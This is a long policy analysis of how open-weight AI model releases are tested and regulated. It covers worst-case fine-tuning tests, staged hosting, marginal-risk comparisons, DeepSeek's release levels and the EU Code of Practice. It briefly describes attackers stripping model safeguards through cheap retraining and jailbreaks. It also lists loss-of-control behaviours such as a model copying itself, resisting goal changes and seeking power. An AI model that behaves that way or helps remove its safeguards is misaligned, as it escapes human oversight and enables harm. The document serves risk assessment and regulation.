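For a worst-case test, the developer should also state how much the attacker could spend. Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, while OpenAI assumed a budget at least a thousand times larger. With results at several budgets, a regulator could tell whether a model becomes dangerous after a weekend's work or only after a major project. Results at high budgets are relevant to novices too, because once a well-funded attacker shares the retrained weights, nobody else has to pay for the retraining.

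Publishing all of this doesn't have to help attackers much. OpenAI released its scores and a general description of its approach but withheld the details and the model. A regulator could ask to see the rest in confidence.

### Hosting first, weights later

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. Until then, the developer can do everything a closed developer can.

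During a hosted period, thousands of users can find jailbreaks and odd behaviour that a small team missed in laboratory tests. The logs also show how many people ask for dangerous help and what they ask for. This helps developers estimate how many people will attempt misuse, which is one of the hardest parts of estimating residual risk. Outside experts get time to run their own tests, and defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have private copies.

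Two weeks is probably too short for much of this. Suppose that a model has a serious fault which its users and testers would take ten weeks to find on average, searching at a steady pace. The chance that they find it within *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

This gives 18% after two weeks and about 59% after two months. Waiting six months would raise it to 93%.

The absence of incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If monitors see no serious misuse in *n* conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten million conversations without a serious incident are therefore compatible with about 300 in the next billion. This bound assumes that the monitors would have caught every case and that people will behave the same way afterward.

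Hosting a model before releasing its weights can supplement worst-case testing but can't replace it. Careful attackers who know that the weights are coming probably won't use the monitored service first, because waiting a few weeks lets them work in private and keep their methods secret until the developer can no longer respond. Some attacks also require direct access to the weights, so hosted use can't expose them however long it lasts. The number of malicious requests during the hosted period is therefore only a minimum estimate of attempted misuse, and the number that succeeded is a poor guide to success after publication.

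Developers can narrow this gap by giving the weights to a few trusted testers during the hosted period. A government institute that has the weights can retrain the model as an attacker would, while the developer can still change its plans. The testers would need strong security of their own.

### Kimi K3's two weeks

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised its weights by the end of the month. About a week after the launch, on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint preliminary assessment. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking. Moonshot released the weights within days of the assessment.

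The agencies also measured how far K3 could get through a long attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further behind the American models than the step counts suggest. The agencies still judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

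The hosted period worked, in that outsiders found the weakness while Moonshot still held the weights, but Moonshot published them anyway. It may have considered the risk acceptable because K3 was well behind the best closed models. But announcing a publication date makes it embarrassing and costly to stop, and a week is very little time to retrain a model of that size. Moonshot did cut security material from the training of K3.1 Pro, which came out in November, but by then K3 had been available to anyone for three months.

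A regulator could make staging more useful by asking the developer to state, before the hosted period begins, which findings would delay or cancel the release of the weights. The developer would also have to publish its decision and its reasons. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy goes partway by requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights.

Meta took longer to release the weights of Muse Spark. In August 2026 it released a new model for developers with a manifesto in favour of open-source AI, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The Muse Spark weights followed about two months later, after the extra safety training described earlier, which users can remove. A hosted period is most useful for deciding whether to release the weights at all.

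A staged release costs little for a company that already sells access to its models, because it earns money during the wait. A university group without a hosted service would have to pay another firm to run the model, or find testers instead. The delay most hurts users who need the weights at once, such as a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server. Waiting some months for a new model is inconvenient for them, but they can use older ones in the meantime.

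### What recent releases published

In mid-2025 very little of this evidence was public. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short safety section showing low compliance with requests about subjects such as fraud and crime. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

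The table covers more recent releases, with gpt-oss for comparison. Where an entry reads "not checked", the developer may have published more.

| Release | Safety evidence published before or with the weights | Test after adversarial further training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Study of biology and cybersecurity risks | Yes, in both areas |
| Amazon Ergo | Model card not checked; launch announcement gives capability scores | Not checked |
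| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking scores with and without the security training data; model card not checked | None in Moonshot's account of the cuts |
| Muse Spark Open | Statement that it met Meta's thresholds for release; detailed results in a model card (not checked); full report promised | None mentioned in the announcement; model card not checked |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Qwen 3.8 (preview) | Not checked | Not checked |
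| GLM-5.3 | Two-week delay for safety work announced; model card not checked | Not checked |

Meta's earlier reports show how much a developer can publish about a hosted model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, as well as how the company secures the model's weights and how it decided to launch. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same areas for the next version and adds the results of attempts to break the model's protections.

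These reports are only partly useful for judging Muse Spark Open. The published weights come from version 1.2, as PyTorch notes, and a later version is likely to be more capable. The sections on weight security do not apply to a model that anyone can download, and downloaded copies lack any protection that Meta's servers provided. The evidence on abilities is the most applicable, as a minimum for the newer model.

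For the open version, Meta says that the results demonstrate "strong safeguards" and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether anyone tried to undo the extra safety training before measuring those safeguards. If nobody did, the results apply only to people who use the model as released, and the people a regulator worries about most will modify it. Meta also published the weights on 15 October, before the full evaluation report, so outsiders couldn't examine the complete evidence while there was still time to object. Requiring developers to publish the report some weeks before the weights would be a small burden, since they need the results for their own release decision anyway.

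Amazon gives far more detail about what Ergo can do. Ergo solved 65.4% of a set of software engineering tasks that Amazon had kept out of its training data, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation. Writing software and exploiting its flaws require many of the same skills, so scores like these are a reason to test for hacking ability. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out how the company plans to identify, assess and manage severe risks from its models, and METR commented on a draft. The framework commits Amazon to a process, but a regulator would need the results of that process to judge Ergo.

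Model cards can also leave out information that outsiders need to check a result. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 on its platform, notes that the original model card does not disclose which datasets Moonshot used for pretraining, or how it collected and labelled them. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell which dangerous subjects the model's training data covered. A low score on a dangerous-knowledge test could then mean either that the model never learned the material or that it has learned not to reveal it.

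## Comparing a release with models already available

An attacker who can't get one model will use another, so test results alone don't show how much harm a release will cause. Regulators and developers therefore also ask about its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with available models and other tools. If *A* is everything already available and *R*(*A*) is the harm expected each year with those tools around, the marginal risk of releasing a new model *m* is

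*R*(*A* + *m*) − *R*(*A*)

The marginal risk of releasing a very dangerous model may be low if people already have a similar one on their own machines, and may be lower than that of a less dangerous model that is the first of its kind.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea into the debate about open weights. Many earlier warnings described harm that somebody could do with an open model but did not address whether the same person could do it with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims such a risk should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily society could defend itself, and state their assumptions. Most of the studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps.

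The method doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their assessment of software flaw searches is nearly three years old and can't be applied to a model like GLM-5.3.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, took the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

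### Three comparators

People who call a release's marginal risk low may be comparing the release with no model, with the strongest model anyone can download, or with the strongest closed model. These comparisons can give very different answers. Suppose 100 novices attempt the same harmful project, with these invented success rates.

| Help available | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks only | 5 |
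| Strongest closed model, safeguards on | 7 |
| Strongest downloadable model | 20 |
| New open-weight model | 24 |
| Strongest closed model, safeguards off | 40 |

The new model adds 19 successes compared with no model. This figure is useful for judging how dangerous AI models have become in general, but it overstates the effect of this release, because the novices could already download a model with which 20 of them succeed. The new model adds 4 successes compared with that one, and this difference is its marginal risk.

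"Closed models can already do this" is a poor defence of an open release unless people can get the closed models to do it. With its safeguards off, the closed model produces 16 more successes than the new open model, so a developer looking only at that result might conclude that the open release gives attackers nothing new. But attackers can use the closed model in that state only if they steal its weights or defeat its safeguards. With the safeguards on, it produces only 7 successes.

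OpenAI relied partly on a comparison of this kind when it measured gpt-oss against a version of o3 without refusals. This favored gpt-oss to the extent that o3's safeguards worked, because it assumed that the capabilities they blocked were already available. That assumption becomes harder to defend as closed developers' filters improve.

The strongest closed model is more useful as a warning than as a baseline. If an open release would match it, people would get, without safeguards, an ability that had previously been available only with them. There would be no earlier open release from which to judge the effects.

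### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, includes both the open and the closed comparison. The 12-page document publicly summarizes the company's internal rules, including its separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing the weights.

The policy covers four areas of risk. 观察者网 describes three of them as large-scale cyberattacks, help with making or using chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or those who make very important decisions. The fourth is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to 赵, DeepSeek's examples include a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and building or improving AI systems on its own.

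DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area instead of relying on its overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be at the lowest level for biology and the highest for hacking. This is sensible because a model with mediocre average scores can still be the best available tool for one kind of attack.

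In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading models available only through a controlled service. The conditions below come from Yicai Global and Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026), a detailed account on a Chinese technology site.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
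| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, guardrail-free testing, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient, internally recorded safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A model that reaches L3 in any one area triggers the strictest conditions, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek could still offer such a model as a hosted service if the remaining risk there was acceptable.

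At L2, DeepSeek must prioritise mitigations that still work after publication, which favours filtering the training data over adding filters to its servers. It only has to consider a staged release, so it can decide against one and still comply. Zhidongxi lists testing without guardrails among the L2 conditions, while TechNode reports that every model proposed for open release must undergo it. The broader rule makes more sense, because L1 models also lose the service's filters.

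A red line is a level of danger that the company commits not to cross. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports five kinds of red line across the four areas, each defined by where the model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. The same ability could therefore cross a red line in a downloadable model but not in a monitored service.

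According to Zhidongxi, DeepSeek staff must also record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the release contributes to the risk, both on its own and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release doesn't go ahead. ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can then pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities.

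The measures for open releases also include licence terms. Zhidongxi says that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover all four kinds of harm. DeepSeek usually uses the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid misuse, so it would have to add separate terms or change its licence for this measure to have any effect.

### The committee and what stays internal

Any model at L2 or above needs the ethics committee's approval before publication. The committee also oversees the policy, considers major revisions to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, according to 观察者网. A chair and two vice-chairs lead the committee. Its members include people from the product and operations teams, so people with a commercial interest in a release can take part in approving it.

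The committee and the evaluators have a lot of room for judgement in choosing the models for comparison, deciding which tests count, and combining several scores into one level. The most important decision is how much safety margin is sufficient at L3. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin.

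DeepSeek promises that each model card will include the risks it assessed, its reasons for publishing, and a summary of the test results, including any from outside evaluators. That should be enough to show whether DeepSeek followed its procedure. To check whether it put a model at the right level, a regulator would also need the comparison scores and, for an L3 model, the analysis of the margin.

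Expert judgement is hard to avoid because nobody can yet measure a model's risk precisely enough to set a reliable numerical limit. But before testing, a company could at least state which comparison models and tests it will use. Otherwise, staff who want to publish can look for the combination that produces L1.

### Why a small addition may need few safeguards

The best argument for DeepSeek's lenient treatment of L1 follows from the test of gross disproportion. If attackers can already download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one reduces risk very little but deprives its intended users of all its benefits. A burdensome safeguard could then fail even this test, which leans toward safety.

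Comparing a release with models already available also helps small developers, such as a university that publishes a modest research model and can't afford a full worst-case test. The EU's code of practice has an exemption for weaker models too.

Developers can extend the argument to models that are stronger than anything available. If a rival is going to publish an equally strong model soon, releasing one now only brings the harm forward. Where the release causes *h* extra successful attacks a month and the rival is *d* months behind, the total added harm is roughly

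*h* × *d*

Three extra attacks a month over a four-month lead would total 12, however long people keep using the model. Several companies are competing to publish the best open-weight model, so the lead, *d*, may often be short.

But a delay of months can be valuable, because defenders can use it to repair software before attackers get the stronger model. The argument also depends on the rival publishing regardless. If the rival is waiting to see what others do, the developer that goes first may cause the release it cited to justify its own.

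Comparing models only by ability also leaves out how many people can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more hardware than Muse Spark Open. A third model, weaker than both, might run on an ordinary laptop and become the most capable tool that thousands of attackers could use in private. It would be at L1 under DeepSeek's definition, yet it could pose more marginal risk than a stronger model that needs a data centre. A better comparison would use the strongest model that attackers can already run at each of several budgets.

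Testers should also compare the models in the state an attacker would put them in. A strong model with dangerous biology filtered out may be less useful for making a weapon than a weaker, unfiltered one. Rating each area separately helps reveal this, if testers remove refusals from both models and give both the same extra training.

### How small additions accumulate

Judging each release against the strongest model already available means that the comparison keeps moving. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after eight releases is

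1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

times the original level. Every developer has followed the rule, and the risk has more than doubled.

Z.ai, Meta, Moonshot and Amazon published five prominent open-weight models between late July and the start of December 2026, roughly one a month. Not all of them will have been riskier than the one before. But if this pace continued and each release raised the risk by the full 10% allowed, the risk would double in about eight months.

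Steps of this size are also hard to detect. Suppose one model succeeds at 50% of hacking tasks and the next at 55%, which is 10% more. Testers who gave each model a separate random sample of tasks would need about 1,600 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce that number, but few dangerous-capability tests have anywhere near 1,600 tasks, so a developer could honestly report no significant increase eight times in a row.

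Harm can accumulate even with only two developers. Suppose that two companies are about to publish equally capable models, and that a year's expected harm is 10 units if neither does, 30 if one does and 31 if both do. Each company can point out that its release adds only one unit if the other company also releases, but the two releases together add 21. Averaging the harm each company adds over the two possible orders of release would assign each 10.5 units, which at least accounts for the whole increase.

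A careless competitor makes the problem worse. Once it publishes a dangerous model, other developers can publish slightly weaker ones and correctly claim that these add little to what attackers can already do, so one bad decision permanently raises the baseline for comparison. Closed developers also use this reasoning in their plans. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

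DeepSeek's levels are open to the same problem because both of their reference points move. If a rival publishes a stronger model while DeepSeek is preparing the red-line analysis for a model at L2, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 although it hasn't changed. The policy requires the red-line analysis and the committee's approval only from L2 upward, so DeepSeek could publish without either, even if both models were past a red line.

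DeepSeek could sometimes be right to release the model, because the rival's weights are already public and attackers will probably prefer them. But a second model can add some risk, for instance because it is better at one part of an attack or cheaper to run. If developers see the first company to publish take all the blame while the others follow without any extra work, each also has a reason to wait for somebody else's mistake.

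The 10% example does leave out improvements in defence. If defenders cut the risk by 5% between releases, for example by repairing flaws that the new models help them find, the risk after eight releases is

(1.1 × 0.95)⁸ ≈ 1.42

times the original level. Holding it steady would take a cut of about 9% each time. Defenders may manage this in cybersecurity, where they can use the same models to find flaws and distribute a repair within days. It is much less likely in biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer.

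### Fixed red lines and an agreed starting point

To stop the comparison from drifting, a regulator could set a red line that no release may cross, whatever models are already available. It could also measure every release against the models that were public on an agreed date, so that increases in risk since then are counted together. The table applies these rules to a series of releases, each 10% riskier than the last, starting from a risk level of 100.

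| Rule | First release it blocks | Highest level it allows in this series |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the strongest available model | None | No limit |
| At most 50% above the level on the agreed date | Fifth | 146 |
| Below a red line set at 200 | Eighth | 195 |

Now suppose a careless developer ignores the rules after the third release and publishes a model at 180. The moving rule would let the next developer publish a model at up to 198. The rule with an agreed starting point would still block anything above 150, and the red line would still be at 200.

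Both fixed rules have drawbacks. After the careless release, the starting-point rule would stop a careful developer from publishing a model at 160, even though attackers could already download one at 180. Legitimate users would lose a better-protected model, and the public would be little safer. The rule would eventually block almost everything if its starting date were far in the past, and a recent date would allow whatever risk had built up before it.

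A regulator could deal with this by using the two comparisons for different purposes. The current comparison shows how much harm blocking a release would prevent. The fixed one could determine how much testing and mitigation the developer must do. In the example, the developer at 160 might be allowed to publish, but only after a worst-case test and whatever data filtering was reasonably practicable. The regulator could also exclude from the comparison any model whose developer hadn't met the standard, so that careless releases wouldn't reduce other developers' duties.

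Red lines don't depend on what competitors do, but they are only as good as the measurements behind them. A company has to translate a statement such as "the model must not enable a novice to cause mass casualties" into test results, and experts can disagree about how. Red lines can also change. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the second version of an outside framework, and a third version might contain different ones. A regulator that relied on red lines would need to approve changes, or at least know about them in advance.

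DeepSeek could close the largest gap in its policy by doing a short red-line analysis for L1 models too. This would take little work for most of them, since they would be far from any red line. The analysis would matter only when the strongest open-weight model was itself close to a red line or past it. DeepSeek already records a release's cumulative contribution to each risk, so it could also set a level at which that total triggers the committee's review.

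If the main open-weight developers all limit their models' hacking abilities, the strongest downloadable model will improve more slowly at hacking, and each developer will have less reason to say that somebody else would publish the same thing anyway. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. Moonshot had already made similar cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro. These limits are voluntary, though, and one company that ignores them can undo much of the benefit.

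### The same model under different comparisons

How much of an advance a release makes can depend heavily on which model it is compared with. In Moonshot's hacking test, for example, K3.1 Pro solved far more tasks than Kimi K3 but slightly fewer than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

If DeepSeek's levels were applied to this test alone, K3.1 Pro would be at L1 when compared with V4.1-Flash, the strongest open-weight model. If K3 had been the strongest instead, K3.1 Pro would have been at L2 or higher and would have needed a red-line analysis. The version of K3.1 Pro trained without Moonshot's cuts beat V4.1-Flash and would also have been at L2 or higher, so the cuts were just enough to lower its level.

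The safeguards may have been sufficient by a margin of only one task. Moonshot's four published scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 correct answers out of 21. If the test did have 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro scored one task below V4.1-Flash, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A company that uses a sharp boundary should therefore treat a model as being at the higher level whenever the test can't reliably show which side it is on. By that rule, K3.1 Pro would be at least L2.

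GLM-5.3 raises a similar question when compared with leading closed models. It scores 11 points below the best closed models of October 2026 on Epoch AI's cyber index, which would put it at L2 if it at least matched the strongest open-weight model available at its release. But it scores only 5 points below Claude Mythos Preview, and a cautious evaluator might treat that as a tie and put it at L3.

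The result also depends on whether the comparison includes restricted closed models such as Mythos Preview, which another developer could not simply buy access to and test. Including them would raise the frontier and make L3 harder to reach. DeepSeek's rule would then be more lenient than if they were left out, even though attackers can't use these models either.

A developer faces a stricter test when the gap between open and closed models is narrow, even if the release gives attackers the same gain. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 150 and a developer wants to publish one that scores 160. The new model is at L3 if the best closed model scores 158, and at L2 if the best closed model scores 171. Attackers gain 10 points in both cases. A breakthrough at a closed company would therefore relax the conditions for open releases without making those releases safer.

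Waiting has the same effect. A developer whose model is at L3 today can keep the weights private for six months, by which time the closed frontier will probably have advanced and the model will be at L2. A reasonable argument for waiting is that it gives defenders six months to prepare with the help of stronger closed models. But the developer should have to show that defenders did prepare, because a hospital still running old software will be just as easy to attack with that model as it was before the wait.

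## How laws, codes and scorecards compare open and closed developers

DeepSeek wrote its three levels for its own use and can rewrite them. Legislators and regulators write rules for many developers, so they must decide whether companies that publish their weights should meet the same standard as companies that don't, a separate standard, or none. Most have chosen a single standard but worded some of its duties so that they end once the weights are published.

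| Instrument | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation duties | Exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Same standard |
| EU Code of Practice, safety mitigations | Same standard, applied in light of how the developer releases the model |
| EU Code of Practice, security | Same standard until publication, then none |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Same disclosure duties, with weight security limited to unreleased weights |
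| White House voluntary review | Reportedly not covered |

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads a model to a public repository for download has placed it on the market, so the developer is the provider, not the site that hosts the file. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead.

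The main exemption, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, means providers of open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation ready for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. Article 54 also excuses providers of these models based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about either.

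To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without payment. The MIT licence should meet this condition. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires permission above a certain number of users, does not, so Meta's licence may fail. For safety, the guidelines let a developer verify users' identity and forbid particularly dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. But a gated download needs a licence that forbids sharing, and a developer who uses such a licence loses the exemption.

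Developers of the most capable models do not get these three exemptions. The Act withdraws them if a model poses systemic risk, and it presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties for such models apply to open-source ones too. According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

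These duties stay with the original developer in nearly all cases. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The longest fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times less compute than that threshold. A person who strips the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for $1,200 and reposts it would also be far below it.

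The compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk, but it expects few modifiers to qualify at present. The company that published the original model, which can do nothing about the stripped version, is therefore likely to be the only one with duties toward it.

### The Code's standard for safeguards

Because the Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence.

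The chapter's signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best available methods, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. HSE's good practice is a minimum below best practice, so the EU starts two steps higher. Cost also matters less than in British law. The chapter's principle of proportionality ties the effort to the size of the risk, and small companies get simpler reporting.

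The chapter applies the phrase "state of the art" mainly to the company's safety framework and its methods for testing and estimating risk. An open-weight developer can do all of this as well as a closed one, whereas copying the most advanced closed safeguards would be very hard. Measure 5.1 requires the mitigations themselves to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

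The comparison between open and closed developers depends mostly on that last phrase. A refusal that users can train away in an afternoon may be robust enough for a model on a server, where the developer controls fine-tuning, and clearly inadequate for a model that users can download. The standard is the same for both models, but the developer that publishes its weights needs a different safeguard to meet it.

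Measure 5.1 lists eight kinds of mitigation, from filtering the training data to filtering inputs and outputs. These are only examples, so an open-weight developer doesn't breach the Code just by lacking an output filter. The signatories also recognise that a company which achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means has advanced the state of the art. This principle resembles HSE's rule on substitutes, but it appears among the chapter's opening principles and includes no method for showing that two measures are equal.

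The list mentions publication once, under staged access, where one option is not to make the weights available for download "initially". The drafters evidently expected some developers of these models to publish eventually, and did not treat publication itself as a breach.

The example for data filtering is less well chosen. It covers removing data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answer. The experiments described earlier suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on tendencies. A signatory could follow the example without filtering out precise knowledge, which is the use of filtering that remains most effective after a model's weights are published.

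### Testing under the Code

The testing rules require signatories to try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. For an open-weight model, those people include anyone who can afford to fine-tune it, so the rules come close to demanding a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

This kind of testing also applies to closed developers, because the chapter's definition of a model includes its most advanced versions with few or no safety mitigations. A signatory must also report how the risk with mitigations compares with the risk from the fully capable model. Dombrowski and colleagues recommended this comparison before and after mitigation, and a regulator could use it to compare open and closed developers directly.

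After release, signatories must keep watching for signs that the risk has become unacceptable. Several suggested methods suit open weights, including searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for evidence of misuse. Monitoring reasoning that the developer hides from outsiders is another suggested method, but it applies only to closed models. An open-weight developer can therefore meet this duty without logs, though it will learn less.

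Acting on what the signatory learns is harder. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but open weights can't be recalled. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's abilities and for people disabling its safeguards. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the chapter doesn't set its size, so a signatory could choose a small one even for open weights.

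### Similarly safe or safer models

A signatory can avoid some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Either the reference model was on the market before the Code, or its developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

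The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the signatory can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. Third, no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safety mitigations makes the risk materially greater.

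Equal ability is not enough to make an open release equivalent to a closed one. Suppose a company has a hosted model with strong filters and wants to publish the weights of another model with exactly the same test scores. The new model would pass the second test but probably fail the third, because people who download it won't have the filters. If the company instead used an open-weight model as the reference for a new hosted one, the hosted model could pass all three.

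A signatory that passes doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. It still has to run its own tests, explain the comparison to the AI Office and allow for uncertainty about the reference model.

The Code is stricter about reference models than DeepSeek's policy, which allows a comparison with any company's open-weight model. The Code requires a signatory to have all the information it would need to assess the reference model fully, and downloading the weights doesn't provide that. Most signatories will probably have to compare a model with their own earlier ones.

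Requiring a full assessment of the reference model makes it harder for a signatory to lower the standard by pointing to a careless rival. Models that were on the market before the Code are exempt from this requirement if they meet the other conditions. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That delay is manageable for a hosted model, but for published weights, the missing assessment might arrive long after it could have affected the release.

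### Security until publication

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. They must at least plan for non-state attackers, described in the glossary as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include encryption, a registry of every stored copy of the weights, and background checks on staff who could access them.

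The duty to secure the weights lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. A company may therefore have to protect the weights against a million-euro theft attempt up to the day before publication, even though it can then release them to anyone, including the would-be thieves.

This makes some sense because, until publication, security keeps the developer free to improve the model, delay it or never release it. Commitments 4 and 5 cover whether publishing is safe. They require the developer to find the risk acceptable before placing the model on the market and to apply mitigations that suit how it will release the model.

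A developer assesses the same outcome, outsiders holding the weights, in two parts of its report. In the earlier notation, Commitment 6 deals with *p*, the chance that outsiders get the weights, and the other two commitments deal with *W*, the risk once they have them. A developer that justifies expensive security by saying that theft would be catastrophic has given a high estimate of *W*. If it publishes the same weights a month later and calls the risk acceptable, the AI Office should ask what changed. Extra data filtering or a finished round of repairs by defenders might be a good answer. The end of the security duty can't justify publication, because it is a result of publication.

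The commitment also exempts any model less capable than at least one downloadable model. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But the exemption means that when one company publishes a model's weights, other companies may no longer have to guard the weights of their less capable models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, signatories with less capable closed models gained an argument for the exemption.

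The chapter has no rule for ranking two models with different strengths. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publication, so a closed model could be weaker overall and still more useful to an attacker. The chapter's terms are to be interpreted in light of its purpose, reducing systemic risk. On that basis, the AI Office could require a developer to show that its model is weaker than the open one in every dangerous area before relaxing its security.

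### Who signed

Some developers that publish model weights have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and others have not. As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI, which have each published the weights of at least one model. It also lists Anthropic and Google, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are not listed.

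Before the first signatures came in, Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies. The Code therefore doesn't bind the developers of most of the strong open-weight models discussed here.

A company that doesn't follow the Code must still obey the Act if it places these models on the European market, and it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators will want from such companies. DeepSeek, for example, could offer its own policy and test results, and the Commission would have to judge whether they achieve as much as following the Code would.

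Outsiders may not be able to follow that judgement. CSET criticises the Code for requiring signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only in limited circumstances. A company outside the Code hasn't committed even to that. The public could have very little information for comparing Mistral's safeguards with Moonshot's, even if the Commission has a great deal.

### Three state laws

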